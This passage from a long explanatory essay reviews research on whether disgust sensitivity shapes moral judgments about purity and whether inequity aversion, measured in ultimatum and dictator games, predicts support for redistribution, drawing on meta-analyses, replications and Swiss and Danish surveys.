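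In other studies, easily disgusted people rated foolish students as less competent and gave somewhat more extreme ratings to faces and paintings. The most telling experiment compared disgust with other feelings. Participants looked at pictures chosen to provoke particular feelings and rated how strongly they felt them. They also judged pictures of wrongdoing, such as a carjacking. These are the correlations between each feeling and how wrong the 251 participants thought the acts were:

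| Feeling | Correlation with judging the acts wrong |
|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.43 |
| Negative feeling in general | 0.39 |
| Disgust | 0.35 |
| Anger | 0.35 |
| Fear | 0.34 |
| Tension | 0.33 |

If easily sad people condemn carjacking at least as strongly as easily disgusted people do, disgust is probably not the reason they condemn it. This could explain much of the average correlation of 0.23, which includes many judgments unrelated to purity. It would also explain why disgust sensitivity keeps predicting such judgments. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite work by Hanah Chapman and Adam Anderson (2014) and by Karinen and Chapman (2019) that links disgust to objections to broken conventions and to moral violations in general. In *Trait contempt, anger, disgust, and moral foundation values*, easily disgusted people consistently put more emphasis on care and fairness. In *Age and moral disgust*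 (2025), they judged characters in short stories more severely, regardless of the characters' age.

But Landy and Piazza did not test purity violations, since they deliberately chose acts with nothing infectious in them. If easily disgusted people were just harsh or extreme raters, disgust sensitivity should predict condemnation about equally well for every kind of wrongdoing. Brandt and colleagues instead found an association of 0.40 for purity and no more than 0.27 for any other kind. Harsh raters should also be cold toward both lawyers and prostitutes, but in the 31-country survey easily disgusted people were no colder than others toward lawyers. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also report that easily disgusted Americans have more positive attitudes toward groups that uphold traditional sexual norms, such as evangelicals, which general harshness would not produce.

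Strong feelings in general may therefore explain why easily disgusted people are harsher overall, but they do not easily explain the additional harshness about purity. Some of that difference could still be a statistical artifact. Most people agree that it is wrong to hit a child, and when everyone gives similar answers, no disposition can correlate strongly with them. In the body-odor study, ratings of purity violations varied more than ratings of harm, so they had more room to correlate with disgust sensitivity.

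It is also unclear whether easily saddened or frightened people condemn purity violations as much as easily disgusted people do. Liuzza and colleagues controlled for general emotional reactivity, and the extra effect on purity remained. But their emotion questionnaire used general statements such as "I experience emotions very strongly", while their disgust questionnaire asked about specific situations. Landy and Piazza had used the same emotion questionnaire and concluded that this mismatch makes it a poor comparison. In preliminary results from 298 students in the University of Melbourne's *Personality, emotionality, and morality*, sexual disgust still predicted purity judgments after the researchers accounted for anger and neuroticism, but they also measured those as general traits. A fairer test would repeat Landy and Piazza's picture experiment with purity violations in place of carjackings.

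### Weirdness and harm

Purity violations in these studies also tend to be strange. Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that this strangeness, rather than any special connection with disgust, may distinguish them from harmful acts. For example, a man having sex with a frozen chicken is far less common than someone hitting a child. If easily disgusted people are just uncomfortable with anything unusual, they would condemn such acts more even if they didn't care about purity.

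According to Liuzza and colleagues, Brandt's team measured how much people mind deviance in general and found that this did not predict moral condemnation. Wagemans, Brandt and Zeelenberg then examined disgust questionnaires, which contain some odd situations of their own, in *Weirdness of disgust sensitivity items predicts their relationship to purity moral judgments* (2019). They found that the weirdness of the items predicted how they related to purity judgments. But when they removed the weirdest items, disgust sensitivity was still more closely linked to purity than to other concerns.

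This addresses the weirdness of the disgust questions, but not the weirdness of the moral violations. Liuzza and colleagues tried to address the second problem by asking participants how likely they would be to show the person that the behavior was inappropriate. Participants gave lower ratings to the purity violations than to the harmful acts, which the researchers took as evidence against the weirdness explanation. But this question seems to measure willingness to confront someone, and many people would avoid confronting a man who is having sex with a chicken even if they thought his behavior was wrong. Common acts that some people consider impure, such as casual sex, make a better test because they are not weird. For these acts, the evidence is the small correlation between pathogen disgust and coldness toward promiscuous people.

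Rationalists like May argue instead that people condemn disgusting acts because they think the acts do harm. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, found support for this in three studies. People condemned acts more when the acts disgusted them, even supposedly harmless purity violations. But in many cases this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how harmful people thought the acts were. The dinner-guest experiment by Royzman and colleagues had a similar result.

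However, disgust may itself lead people to see harm, as it perhaps did with Haidt's story about the brother and sister. If Ruth's disgust makes her think that casual sex damages people, her belief about harm will predict her judgment very well, even though the belief comes partly from her disgust. Statistical analyses like Schein's cannot determine whether the disgust or the belief came first. Experiments that provoke disgust could in principle do better.

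### Condemnation and weight

Most of these studies measure how strongly people condemn an act or endorse a value. Caven's claim is about how much weight people give a value relative to their other values, which can differ from both measures. Ruth might give a one-night stand the highest possible rating for wrongness and still oppose any law against it because she cares more about freedom. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire doesn't establish relative weight either, since people rate each concern separately and can give all of them top marks.

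Comparing how the same person rates purity and harm comes closer to measuring the weight they give purity, because it shows whether disgust goes with caring about purity in particular. On this comparison, the body-odor study found a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. Even a large difference would not show what people would do if they had to choose between the two.

A more direct test would ask people to trade purity against money. Suppose a town could pay for a new clinic by licensing a strip club. Researchers could ask residents how much money the club would have to bring in before they would accept it, and see whether easily disgusted residents name a higher amount. They would also have to ask why residents objected, since some might worry about the women who work there and not about purity. Economists already measure inequity aversion in a similar way.

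## Does feeling disgust make moral judgment harsher?

Correlations can't show whether Ruth condemns casual sex because it disgusts her or finds it disgusting because she condemns it. To find out, psychologists have tried to make people more or less disgusted and checked whether their moral judgments change.

Disgust may result from moral judgments, make those judgments harsher, or make morally neutral acts seem wrong, and it could do all three. If it were only a result, easily disgusted people might still care more about purity, but only because caring about purity had made them easily disgusted, which is the reverse of what Caven claims.

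### Disgust as a consequence

People report disgust at moral offenses. In *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini pooled 78 studies of this effect and found that offenses raised disgust by an average of 0.55 standard deviations. The effect was larger for sexual offenses (0.80) than for social issues (0.43).

It is less clear that the disgust people report at wrongdoing is the same feeling they get from rotten food. In *What Disgust Does and Does Not Do for Moral Cognition*, Piazza, Landy and colleagues describe research in which the word "disgust" tended to remind people of lying, cheating and unfairness, much as "anger" did, while "grossed out" reminded them of blood, vomit and dead bodies. Salvo and colleagues found similar effects whether researchers used questionnaires, bodily responses or behavior such as washing, which suggests that loose wording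 is not the whole explanation. But Piazza and colleagues point out that observers often read the standard disgust face, a wrinkled nose and raised lip, as anger. When people were asked which face someone would make at bullying or stealing, they mostly chose that one and hardly ever chose the face of someone about to vomit.

Many moral offenses also involve something physically disgusting. *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* found that people associated disgust mainly with possible infection, even when the act was good, as when a nurse changes a patient's feces-covered sheets. Once the researchers separated infection from immorality, the link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared.

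### The usual experiment

Researchers usually test whether disgust makes moral judgment harsher by provoking disgust with something unrelated to morality. They randomly assign some participants to smell something foul, taste something bitter or watch a film clip involving feces, and give the others a neutral experience. Everyone then reads short stories about acts such as shoplifting or eating a dead pet, and rates how wrong each act was. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from moral views they already held. The hypothesis is that people mistake the disgust they were made to feel for a reaction to the story.

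Landy and Goodwin's *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) pooled 50 such experiments, published and unpublished. Disgust made judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the disgusted group would judge more harshly than one from the control group about 53% of the time.

Even this may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish positive results than null ones. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a method that uses lopsidedness in the results to estimate which studies are missing, then fills them in. The corrected effect was −0.01. This estimate is rough because results can be lopsided for other reasons, for example if smaller studies used stronger smells. But Landy and Goodwin also treated 0.11 as an upper bound because people who have to sit in a stench for no good reason may be annoyed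 with the experimenter, which could make them judge more harshly.

### Why a larger analysis found a larger effect

Salvo and colleagues also pooled studies of amplification and found a much higher average effect size, 0.40, across 101 studies and 18,180 participants. (They used Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d.) However, 49 of the studies were correlational, and many of these were surveys like those in the previous section.

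Researchers combine surveys with experiments by converting each correlation r into a difference between groups, using the formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.23, the average that Donner and colleagues found between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment, becomes a d of about 0.47. Such a survey raises the pooled average as much as an experiment with a fairly large effect, even though it can't show causation. So the figure of 0.40 does not measure how much disgust changes moral judgment.

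The separate figures are more informative:

| Studies | Number | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin: experiments | 50 | 0.11 |
| The same, corrected for publication bias | 50 | −0.01 |
| Salvo and colleagues: all studies | 101 | 0.40 |
| Lasting disgust sensitivity (trait) | 40 | 0.54 |
| Passing disgust (state) | 61 | 0.30 |
| Disgusting tastes, smells, sights and so on | 17 | 0.41 |
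| Dirty or polluted surroundings | 7 | 0.05 |
| Washing, or reminders of cleanliness | 21 | 0.00 |

Salvo and colleagues concluded that lasting disgust sensitivity may matter more to moral judgment than a passing feeling of disgust. But the effect size of 0.54 for disgust sensitivity is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26, so it is mostly the same link that surveys had already found. Comparing it with an experimental effect can't show which kind of disgust has more influence.

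The figure of 0.30 for passing disgust also includes correlational studies. At least nine of its 61 studies must have been correlational, because only 52 of the full 101 were not. The last three rows of the table cover the 45 studies that the researchers could sort by how they manipulated disgust. A simple average of these is about 0.16, much closer to Landy and Goodwin's 0.11.

Publication bias may have raised these numbers too, because Salvo and colleagues left out unpublished work. They tested for bias and found no clear sign, but such tests mostly check whether smaller studies report larger effects. Here the trait studies had larger effects and more participants, about 280 on average compared with 115 for studies of passing disgust. Combining the two kinds of study could hide the pattern the tests are meant to detect.

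The best remaining evidence for amplification comes from the 17 studies that used tastes, smells and other sensations. Landy and Goodwin also found the strongest effects for tastes and smells.

### The bitter drink

The most striking taste experiment appeared in *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (2011), by Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz. They gave 57 people water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, an herbal digestive aid that most people find revolting. Those who drank the bitters judged six offenses far more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22). When Simone Schnall and colleagues defended the amplification effect against Landy and Goodwin, they suggested that tastes might be especially powerful.

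Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment 11 times at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. People who drank the bitters rated them 5.84 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.36 for water. But their moral judgments were only 0.10 standard deviations harsher than those of the water drinkers, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.26. Their judgments were 0.05 standard deviations more lenient than those of the punch drinkers.

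A more sensitive analysis did find that people judged more harshly after bitters than after water, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was larger among people who hadn't guessed the study's purpose. They averaged 72.4 after bitters, 72.2 after sweet punch and 67.9 after water. The gap between bitters and water fits the idea that disgust affects people only if they don't notice where it comes from, but disgust can't explain why punch would make people harsher too. Perhaps any strong flavor makes people slightly harsher than water does. Ghelfi and colleagues also looked at only the two purity stories, in which one man has sex with his second cousin and another eats his dead dog. The bitters didn't make people harsher than both other drinks there either.

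The replication rules out an effect anywhere near the original one. It can't rule out an effect of 0.11, because an experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Salvo and colleagues included the original bitter-drink experiment in their analysis but not this replication, which was about 20 times larger.

Other large replications have also failed. Piazza and colleagues report that in 2016 Johnson and colleagues found no effect of induced disgust on moral judgment. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, Johnson's team also found no support for Schnall's suggestion that the effect is stronger in people who pay close attention to their bodies.

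Disgust could affect many people's moral judgments even if its average effect is near zero, because it could make some people harsher and others more lenient. *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* reports that the effect of subtle disgust cues depended on how easily disgusted people were. This finding would need a large replication before it could support the claim that disgust makes moral judgment harsher.

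### Disgust or any unpleasant feeling

Most of these experiments compared disgust with a neutral state or with sadness, so any effect could come from feeling bad or agitated in general. Piazza and colleagues describe two studies from 2013 that also provoked fear, grief and excitement. All of these feelings made moral judgments harsher than a neutral state did, and none had a different effect from disgust. In a follow-up, fast music made people judge more harshly than slow music did.

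Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, compared disgust with physical discomfort. While judging offenses, 77 students held a gloved hand in lukewarm water, ice water or a mixture of canned soup, black beans and fried gluten that they believed was vomit. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated moderate offenses, such as lying to a good friend, at 3.42 with the lukewarm water, 3.62 with the fake vomit and 4.08 with the ice water. Only the ice water made a statistically significant difference. It may have had a larger effect because it produced a stronger feeling, since the students reported more discomfort in the ice water than disgust in the fake vomit.

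The researchers then ran a second experiment that separated purity violations from other offenses. People with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other offenses, while people with a hand in ice water did the opposite. Caven would expect this pattern if disgust has a special connection with purity. But in a much larger sample, the bitter drink had no such effect on the two purity stories.

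### Disgust as a moralizer

Researchers have done much less work on whether disgust can turn a neutral act into a moral offense. Piazza and colleagues report that Landy and Goodwin found 13 relevant studies, with an average effect of 0.21. This is larger than the amplification effect, but 13 studies is few, and annoyance at the experimenter could again explain the result.

If disgust does make people see acts as wrong, it can't do so alone, because people find many acts disgusting without thinking them wrong, such as picking one's nose and eating it in private. The TEA model can explain this as a case where our culture never taught us to treat disgust as a moral reason. Piazza and colleagues prefer the explanation that we condemn an act because we know it would disgust other people. On their view, we condemn spitting at the dinner table because it upsets the other guests, but we don't condemn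 private nose-picking because nobody else is there to be upset. A person could then condemn disgusting behavior without feeling any disgust.

### Changing the disgust people feel at the act

Experimenters usually induce disgust with a smell or a drink. Ruth's disgust comes from casual sex itself, and disgust at a foul smell may be a poor substitute for that. A better test would change how disgusting people find the act they are judging.

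Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and a colleague tried to do this with ginger, which reduces nausea, in *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments* (2019). Participants took capsules of either ginger or sugar, and neither they nor the research assistants knew which, Tracy explains in SPSP's *Moral Offense or Stomachache*. After 40 minutes they judged a series of acts. The first of the four studies had 242 participants, according to IFLScience's *Ginger Has a Surprising Effect on the Way You Make Decisions*. In that study, ginger reduced disgust at things like bodily fluids. In the second and fourth, it made people judge moderately bad purity violations less harshly, such as urinating in a public pool or buying an inflatable sex doll that looks like one's receptionist. It made no difference to judgments of more serious purity violations, such as eating one's own dog,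 or of unfair or harmful acts, such as drunk driving.

This is some of the best evidence that disgust amplifies judgments about purity. The ginger acted on disgust at the acts themselves, and its effect was limited to purity. The researchers had predicted that the effect would be limited to moderate cases. Tracy suggests that people rely on their gut feelings when they have no firm opinion. However, the third study had a different result. Ginger removed the tendency of people who are more aware of their bodies to judge more harshly.

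A later experiment casts doubt on the first step, that ginger reduces disgust. In *Effects of Ginger on Disgust, Sexual Arousal, and Sexual Engagement*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave 247 young Chinese adults either ginger or calcium and asked about half of them to smell and touch what they believed were another person's sweat, saliva and sexual fluids. The fake fluids disgusted people, and ginger did not reduce that disgust. But among people who had handled only harmless fluids such as salt water, ginger increased sexual arousal at erotic pictures. Ginger might therefore make people more relaxed about sex dolls for reasons unrelated to nausea, though this wouldn't explain the swimming pool result. Wen and colleagues did not ask for moral judgments, so their experiment is not a direct replication of Tracy's. Their fluids may also have been too disgusting for ginger to help, since Tracy's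 team found effects only in moderate cases.

Other researchers have tried to change disgust by stimulating the brain. Salvo and colleagues describe two studies, from 2018 and 2022, that used a weak electric current to indirectly raise or lower activity in the insula, a region involved in disgust. Raising this activity increased both disgust and the severity of moral judgments, and lowering it reduced both. This happened only for offenses that break a moral rule, not for failures to help others. The results fit Caven's account, but Ottaviani and Salvo led the two studies, so a replication by another team would be valuable. The insula also does much more than produce disgust, and a current applied through the scalp affects other regions before it reaches the insula.

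People can also change a feeling by thinking differently about its cause, which psychologists call reappraisal. In 2014, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues showed people a video of men kissing and told some of them to reappraise their reactions. Conservatives who did this expressed more support for same-sex marriage than those given no such instruction. This suggests disgust was affecting their views, but the instruction may also have made them think of reasons for tolerance or guess what the researchers hoped to find.

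### Passing and lasting disgust

Even if a passing feeling of disgust has no effect on moral judgment, lasting disgust sensitivity could still shape people's morals. A child who is easily disgusted might remember rules about purity better, take them more seriously and seek out friends who agree with them. After 20 years of this, she could care a great deal about purity even if a bad smell had no effect on her judgments on any particular day.

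Adults also have settled opinions about many of the acts in these experiments, and a few minutes of disgust may not change them. People who know that a smell is coming from the trash can may discount the disgust it causes, but they would not discount their disgust at the act itself.

The null results are still a problem for Caven. If the strength of a feeling determines how much a value counts during a judgment, stronger disgust at an act should make people judge it at least a little more harshly. Unlike the experiments with smells and drinks, the ginger studies test this directly, but their support for it is not yet secure. Without that support, the case for lasting disgust depends mostly on correlations, which a religious upbringing or a sexual strategy could also produce.

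To help show whether disgust sensitivity or strict views about purity come first, researchers could measure both in the same children over several years. If disgust shapes values, children who are more easily disgusted at eight should become stricter about purity than other children who held the same views at that age. However, a religious home might still cause both the disgust sensitivity and the stricter views.

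An experiment would have to change people's disgust sensitivity for months or years. Therapists already treat people with severe fears of contamination by having them touch dirty things until their distress fades. Researchers could randomly assign easily disgusted people to this treatment or to a similar one for another fear, such as heights. The therapists would avoid talking about sex or morality. A year later, the researchers would check whether the first group had become less easily disgusted and less strict about purity, but no less strict about theft or cruelty. They would also need to ask what participants consider harmful, since people who learn that dirt is less dangerous than they thought might become less strict for that reason.

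Such a study would need to be fairly large. If the treatment lowered disgust sensitivity by one standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.40 between disgust sensitivity and condemning purity violations came from disgust affecting judgment, views about purity should soften by about 0.40 standard deviations. The researchers would need roughly 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the true effect were only 0.10, about the size of the link between pathogen disgust and coldness toward promiscuous people, they would need nearly 1,600 in each group.

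## Does dislike of unequal shares predict what people call just?

Economists measure inequity aversion by what people give up for equality. This shows how much people care about a value more directly than a disgust questionnaire does. If Caven is right, people who give up more for equality should also be more likely to think justice requires redistributing wealth.

### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, when one person receives x and another receives y, the first person's utility, meaning how good the outcome is for her overall, is:

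U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

max(y − x, 0) is the amount by which she is behind, or zero if she isn't. So α measures how much she minds having less than the other person, and β how much she minds having more. Suppose Ruth gets $4 and Owen gets $6. If Ruth's α is 0.5, being $2 behind lowers the value of the outcome to her by $1, from $4 to $3. For a purely selfish person, α and β are both zero.

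Economists often estimate these numbers with two simple experiments. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is 10 units and the offer, s, is less than half. Accepting would leave the responder 10 − 2s units behind, so it is worth s − α(10 − 2s) to her. Refusing is worth zero. She should therefore refuse any offer below:

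10α / (1 + 2α)

She refuses offers below 1.7 units if her α is 0.25, and below 3.3 if it is 1. The threshold stays below 5 however large α is, so even someone who hates getting less than the other person will accept an equal split.

In the dictator game, one person divides the money and the other has no say. Each extra unit the divider keeps puts her two units further ahead, because the other person loses what she gains. An extra unit is therefore worth 1 − 2β to her. She keeps everything if β is below one half and shares equally if it is above.

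Fehr and Charness (2024) report in *Social Preferences* that dictators typically give away about 20% of the money, while responders in ultimatum games end up with roughly 40%. Many dictators give something between nothing and an equal share, which the formula doesn't allow, so some economists have added squared terms to it. The 20% average alone wouldn't show this problem, because a mixture of people who share equally and people who give nothing could also produce it. Generous offers in the ultimatum game are also weak evidence about β, since a selfish proposer may offer 4 units out of 10 because she is afraid the responder will refuse less.

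The formula does explain why the same people can look fair in one experiment and selfish in another. Suppose a proposer offers 3% of the money to two competing responders and keeps the rest if either accepts. A responder who would normally refuse anything under 40% expects the other to accept, so refusing would not stop the proposer from getting 97%, and the responder may as well try for the 3%. People accept very unequal offers far more often in experiments like this. Someone who accepts a bad deal in a competitive market may therefore dislike inequality as much as someone who refuses one in an ultimatum game.

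### How much people differ

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.47 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.64), and the average β was 0.33 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.40). With these values, a responder would refuse offers below about 2.4 units out of 10, and a dictator would keep everything.

Estimates vary widely around these averages. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, so people in those groups typically didn't mind being behind, or were even glad that the other person had more. Individuals within a group also differ. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, measured α and β in 61 participants at a British university. About 31% had an α below 0.4, so they would accept an offer of 22% of the money. Another 13% had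 an α of at least 4.5, so they would refuse anything below about 45%. And 56% had a β of at least one half, the level at which a dictator should share equally.

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis tested college students, who turn out to be unusual. According to Fehr and Charness, only 7% to 12% of people in student samples are averse to both kinds of inequity, compared with 23% to 68% in broader samples. These are the proportions in four of the broader samples:

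| Sample | Inequality-averse | Altruistic | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (2,794 people) | 64.8% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| Switzerland (815) | 50.8% | 34.4% | not separated | 14.8% |
| United States (1,000) | 41.9% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| Denmark (885) | 23.2% | 47.1% | 8.6% | 20.0% |

Inequality-averse people will pay both to help someone who has less than they do and to take money away from someone who has more. Altruists will pay only to help, and spiteful people will pay only to take money away. It seems unlikely that Germans are really almost three times as likely as Danes to be inequality-averse. A different method put the Danish figure at 37%, so the proportions depend partly on how researchers sort people.

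Caven also needs the differences to last. When researchers retested the German panel two years later, the inequality-averse share had only risen from 65% to 68%. This is encouraging, but the share could stay about the same even if many individuals had switched groups.

It is also unclear whether inequity aversion is one disposition or two. Dislike of having less (α) and dislike of having more (β) correlated at only 0.04 across the studies in the meta-analysis, and at −0.03 across Blanco's 61 participants. In a much larger Danish sample, however, people who disliked having more also tended to dislike having less. Even so, someone who hates having less than others may not mind having more, just as someone disgusted by mold may not mind casual sex.

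### One person in several games

If inequity aversion is a general disposition, measuring it in one situation should help predict what the same person does in another. Blanco and colleagues tested this by having everyone play four games. They estimated each person's α from responses in an ultimatum game and β from a modified dictator game, then used these estimates to predict the person's other decisions.

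In one of these games, two players each had £10 and decided how much to put into a shared pot. Every £1 in the pot paid 70p to each player, so contributing £1 cost a player 30p and gave the other player 70p. According to the formula, people with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. The formula was roughly right about how many people would contribute nothing, but mostly wrong about which ones. Twenty participants had a β below 0.3 and 17 contributed nothing, but only 7 people were in both groups.

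β predicted choices better in a prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved one after the other. If the first player cooperated, the second could cooperate too, for £14 each, or take £17 and leave the first player with £7. Again, only people with a β above 0.3 are predicted to cooperate. Of the 20 people with a lower β, 16 took the £17, compared with 22 of the other 41. The correlation between β and cooperating was 0.34.

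Blanco and colleagues think that different games bring out different motives. The second player in the prisoner's dilemma chooses between an equal outcome and a larger share, as the dictator does. Contributing to the pot depends more on what people expect from the other player. Each person also played each game only once, so chance may have weakened the correlations. It would still be wrong to treat α and β as fixed across situations. They seem to predict decisions fairly well when those decisions are similar to the ones used to measure them, and badly when they are different. They may therefore be poor predictors of how people vote on a wealth tax, which is very different from dividing £20 with a stranger.

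### Is it a feeling?

The formula describes choices, and someone might share equally because she believes she should, without feeling anything about it. In that case, inequity aversion would not be an affective disposition. Caven's argument depends on people having a feeling about unequal shares that varies in strength.

The most relevant evidence comes from Robb Rutledge and colleagues, in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (2016). Participants repeatedly reported how happy they were during a task in which they and a partner won money. Unequal outcomes lowered people's happiness on average, whether they had won more than their partner or less. People differed in how strongly each kind of inequality affected their happiness, and these differences predicted how generous they were in a separate dictator game.

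Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues looked for a similar reaction in the brain in *Neural evidence for inequality-averse social preferences* (2010). They gave one member of each pair a large sum of money, then scanned both members' brains as they considered further payments. Two areas involved in valuing rewards responded more to payments to the other person in people who had received the money, and more to payments to themselves in their poorer partners. This fits a dislike of having either more or less than others. But people also value extra money less when they have just received a lot, which could explain part of the result, and activity in these areas does not show which emotion, if any, a person feels.

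These findings, together with the disgust people report at low offers, make it likely that feelings are involved, but they don't show that the feelings come before the moral judgment. Owen may feel bad about getting more than his partner because he already thinks unequal pay is unfair, as a rationalist would expect. Neither study followed people long enough to show that the differences last.

### Spite, reciprocity and reputation

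People may also refuse low offers for reasons unrelated to equality. A spiteful responder refuses $1 out of $10 because she enjoys the proposer's loss. Researchers have to see what she does when she is ahead to tell her apart from someone who dislikes inequality, since she won't give anything up to help. Spiteful people made up 8% to 14% of the broader samples in the table, too few to explain most refusals.

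Reciprocity is a more serious alternative. A responder may refuse $1 to punish the proposer for making an unkind offer. Researchers can test this with tasks in which the other person makes no choices and so has done nothing to deserve punishment. In an updated version of Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, which Fehr and Charness report, the average α was 0.73 in games where the other player also makes choices, but only 0.27 in dictator experiments. Much of what looks like dislike of being behind in an ultimatum game is therefore probably anger at how the proposer behaved.

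Some experiments suggest that students hardly mind having less than someone else when nobody has treated them badly. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin asked students to choose between an equal split, 400 units each, and an outcome in which they still got 400 but the other person got 750. About 69% chose the unequal outcome. Half of the students even gave up 25 units so that the other person could have 750. But in the broader Swiss sample, about half of the people were willing to pay to make a richer stranger poorer. Reciprocity can't explain this, because the stranger had done nothing to them.

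Concern for reputation could also make people act fairly when they would rather not. Most of these experiments are anonymous and the players never meet again, but participants may still want to impress the experimenter. In a 1994 experiment, dictators did keep more when even the experimenter couldn't see who had made which choice, but later researchers suspected that the elaborate secrecy had made participants doubt whether the other person existed. According to Fehr and Charness, other experiments have found that hiding choices from the experimenter makes little difference. People may also want to look good to themselves, which Nunnari and Pozzi suggest as a reason why β is higher when one person alone is responsible for the outcome.

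Whether people mind inequality among others matters most for Owen's views. In some experiments, an outsider watches a dictator divide money with another person and can pay to punish the dictator for keeping too much. Many outsiders do pay. This shows that people care how strangers treat each other, but the outsiders are reacting to what the dictator did. Large fortunes may arise without unfair treatment, so a person could punish stingy dictators and still not object to billionaires.

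### Support for redistribution

Switzerland is a good place to study how these preferences relate to politics, because its citizens regularly vote on single policies. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, surveyed the 815 Swiss voters in the table above. Each voter made decisions about dividing money with an anonymous stranger. In some, they could pay to give the stranger more, and in others to leave the stranger with less. The researchers used 14 of these decisions to sort people into types. They also asked about four policies: a minimum wage, a basic income, a cap on top salaries at 20 times the company's lowest, and higher taxes on the rich. The tax proposal included a minimum tax of 0.5% on wealth above 2 million francs, which is close to what Owen wants.

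People's survey answers about policy seem to have been sincere. Support was higher in regions where more people had voted for the same kinds of policies, with a correlation of 0.61. Two years later, the researchers gave many of the same people 20 francs to keep or donate to political groups. Those who had supported redistribution in the survey gave more to groups that campaign for it.

Inequality-averse people supported redistribution more than selfish people did, by about 0.32 standard deviations. Among people who earned less than about 6,000 francs a month, the difference was close to zero, presumably because selfish people with low incomes favor redistribution too. Among people who earned more, it was 0.57 standard deviations, which means that if we compared a randomly chosen inequality-averse person and selfish person from this group, the inequality-averse one would be the stronger supporter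 about 66% of the time. The researchers controlled for many other things, including age, education, occupation and trust in politicians.

Support also depended on the kind of policy. Inequality-averse people clearly supported the salary limit and the tax on the rich, which mainly take money from people at the top. Altruists' support for these two policies was about half as strong, and not statistically distinguishable from that of selfish people. This fits the experiments with money, in which altruists did not want to make richer strangers poorer. Neither inequality aversion nor altruism predicted how people would vote on an unrelated issue, so the types are not just a measure of political engagement.

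Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, ran a similar study with about 9,000 Danes. In one task, participants chose between 188 kroner each for themselves and a stranger, or 212 for themselves and 112 for the stranger. In another, the alternative to 188 each was 212 for themselves and 264 for the stranger. Choosing the equal split costs the participant 24 kroner both times, but it makes the stranger richer in the first task and poorer in the second. The researchers ranked participants by how much they gave up in each kind of task, and asked participants whether the government should do more to reduce differences in income.

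This table shows how much more likely people at the top of each ranking were to agree, or to donate to humanitarian charities, than people at the bottom. The researchers took the donations from tax records and controlled for the other rows, as well as for wealth, education and several other things:

| Difference between bottom and top | Wants more redistribution | Donates to charity |
|---|---|---|
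| Dislike of having more than others | +9.8 points | +7.9 points |
| Dislike of having less than others | +9.6 points | −5.6 points |
| Income | −25.2 points | +4.5 points |
| Beliefs about the causes of inequality | −41.6 points | −7.3 points |

A donation helps someone poorer but leaves the donor further behind everyone richer, so people who hate having less than others should be less willing to give. This makes the charity results especially useful, because if the experiment had measured only how nice people are, or how nice they wanted to look, both kinds of inequity aversion should have gone with more donations.

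This evidence linking inequity aversion to support for redistribution is stronger than most of the evidence linking disgust to purity. The sample is large, people paid real money in the experiment, and the researchers measured inequity aversion without asking people about inequality. But the association is modest. People at the very top of the ranking differ from those at the very bottom by about 10 points, so two people half the ranking apart would differ by only about 5 points. People's beliefs about the causes of inequality made about four times as much difference.

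Other studies point in the same direction. *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2017) found that Americans who cared more about equality than about the total amount of money were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. However, its method could not identify people who would pay to make others poorer. In the German sample, *Social preferences and political attitudes* (Kerschbamer and Müller, 2020) found that selfish people were less inclined than the other types to favor redistribution and more likely to vote for right-wing parties. Only about 140 of the Germans were selfish, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

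All of this evidence is correlational, and people's politics might influence how they divide money in an experiment. Inequity aversion also can't be the main influence on what voters want. About half of the Swiss sample was inequality-averse, yet only 35% of Swiss voters had supported a real proposal to limit top salaries to 12 times the lowest. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) report in *What do people value in equality?* that demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among people with the lowest incomes, while inequality within countries has grown. If demand depended mainly on dislike of inequality, it should have risen.

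### Equal shares and deserved shares

One reason for this may be that many people don't object to inequality as such. In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people instead dislike unfairness, which often comes with inequality, and that they prefer a fair but unequal outcome to an unfair but equal one. People asked to describe an ideal distribution of wealth usually choose one that is moderately unequal.

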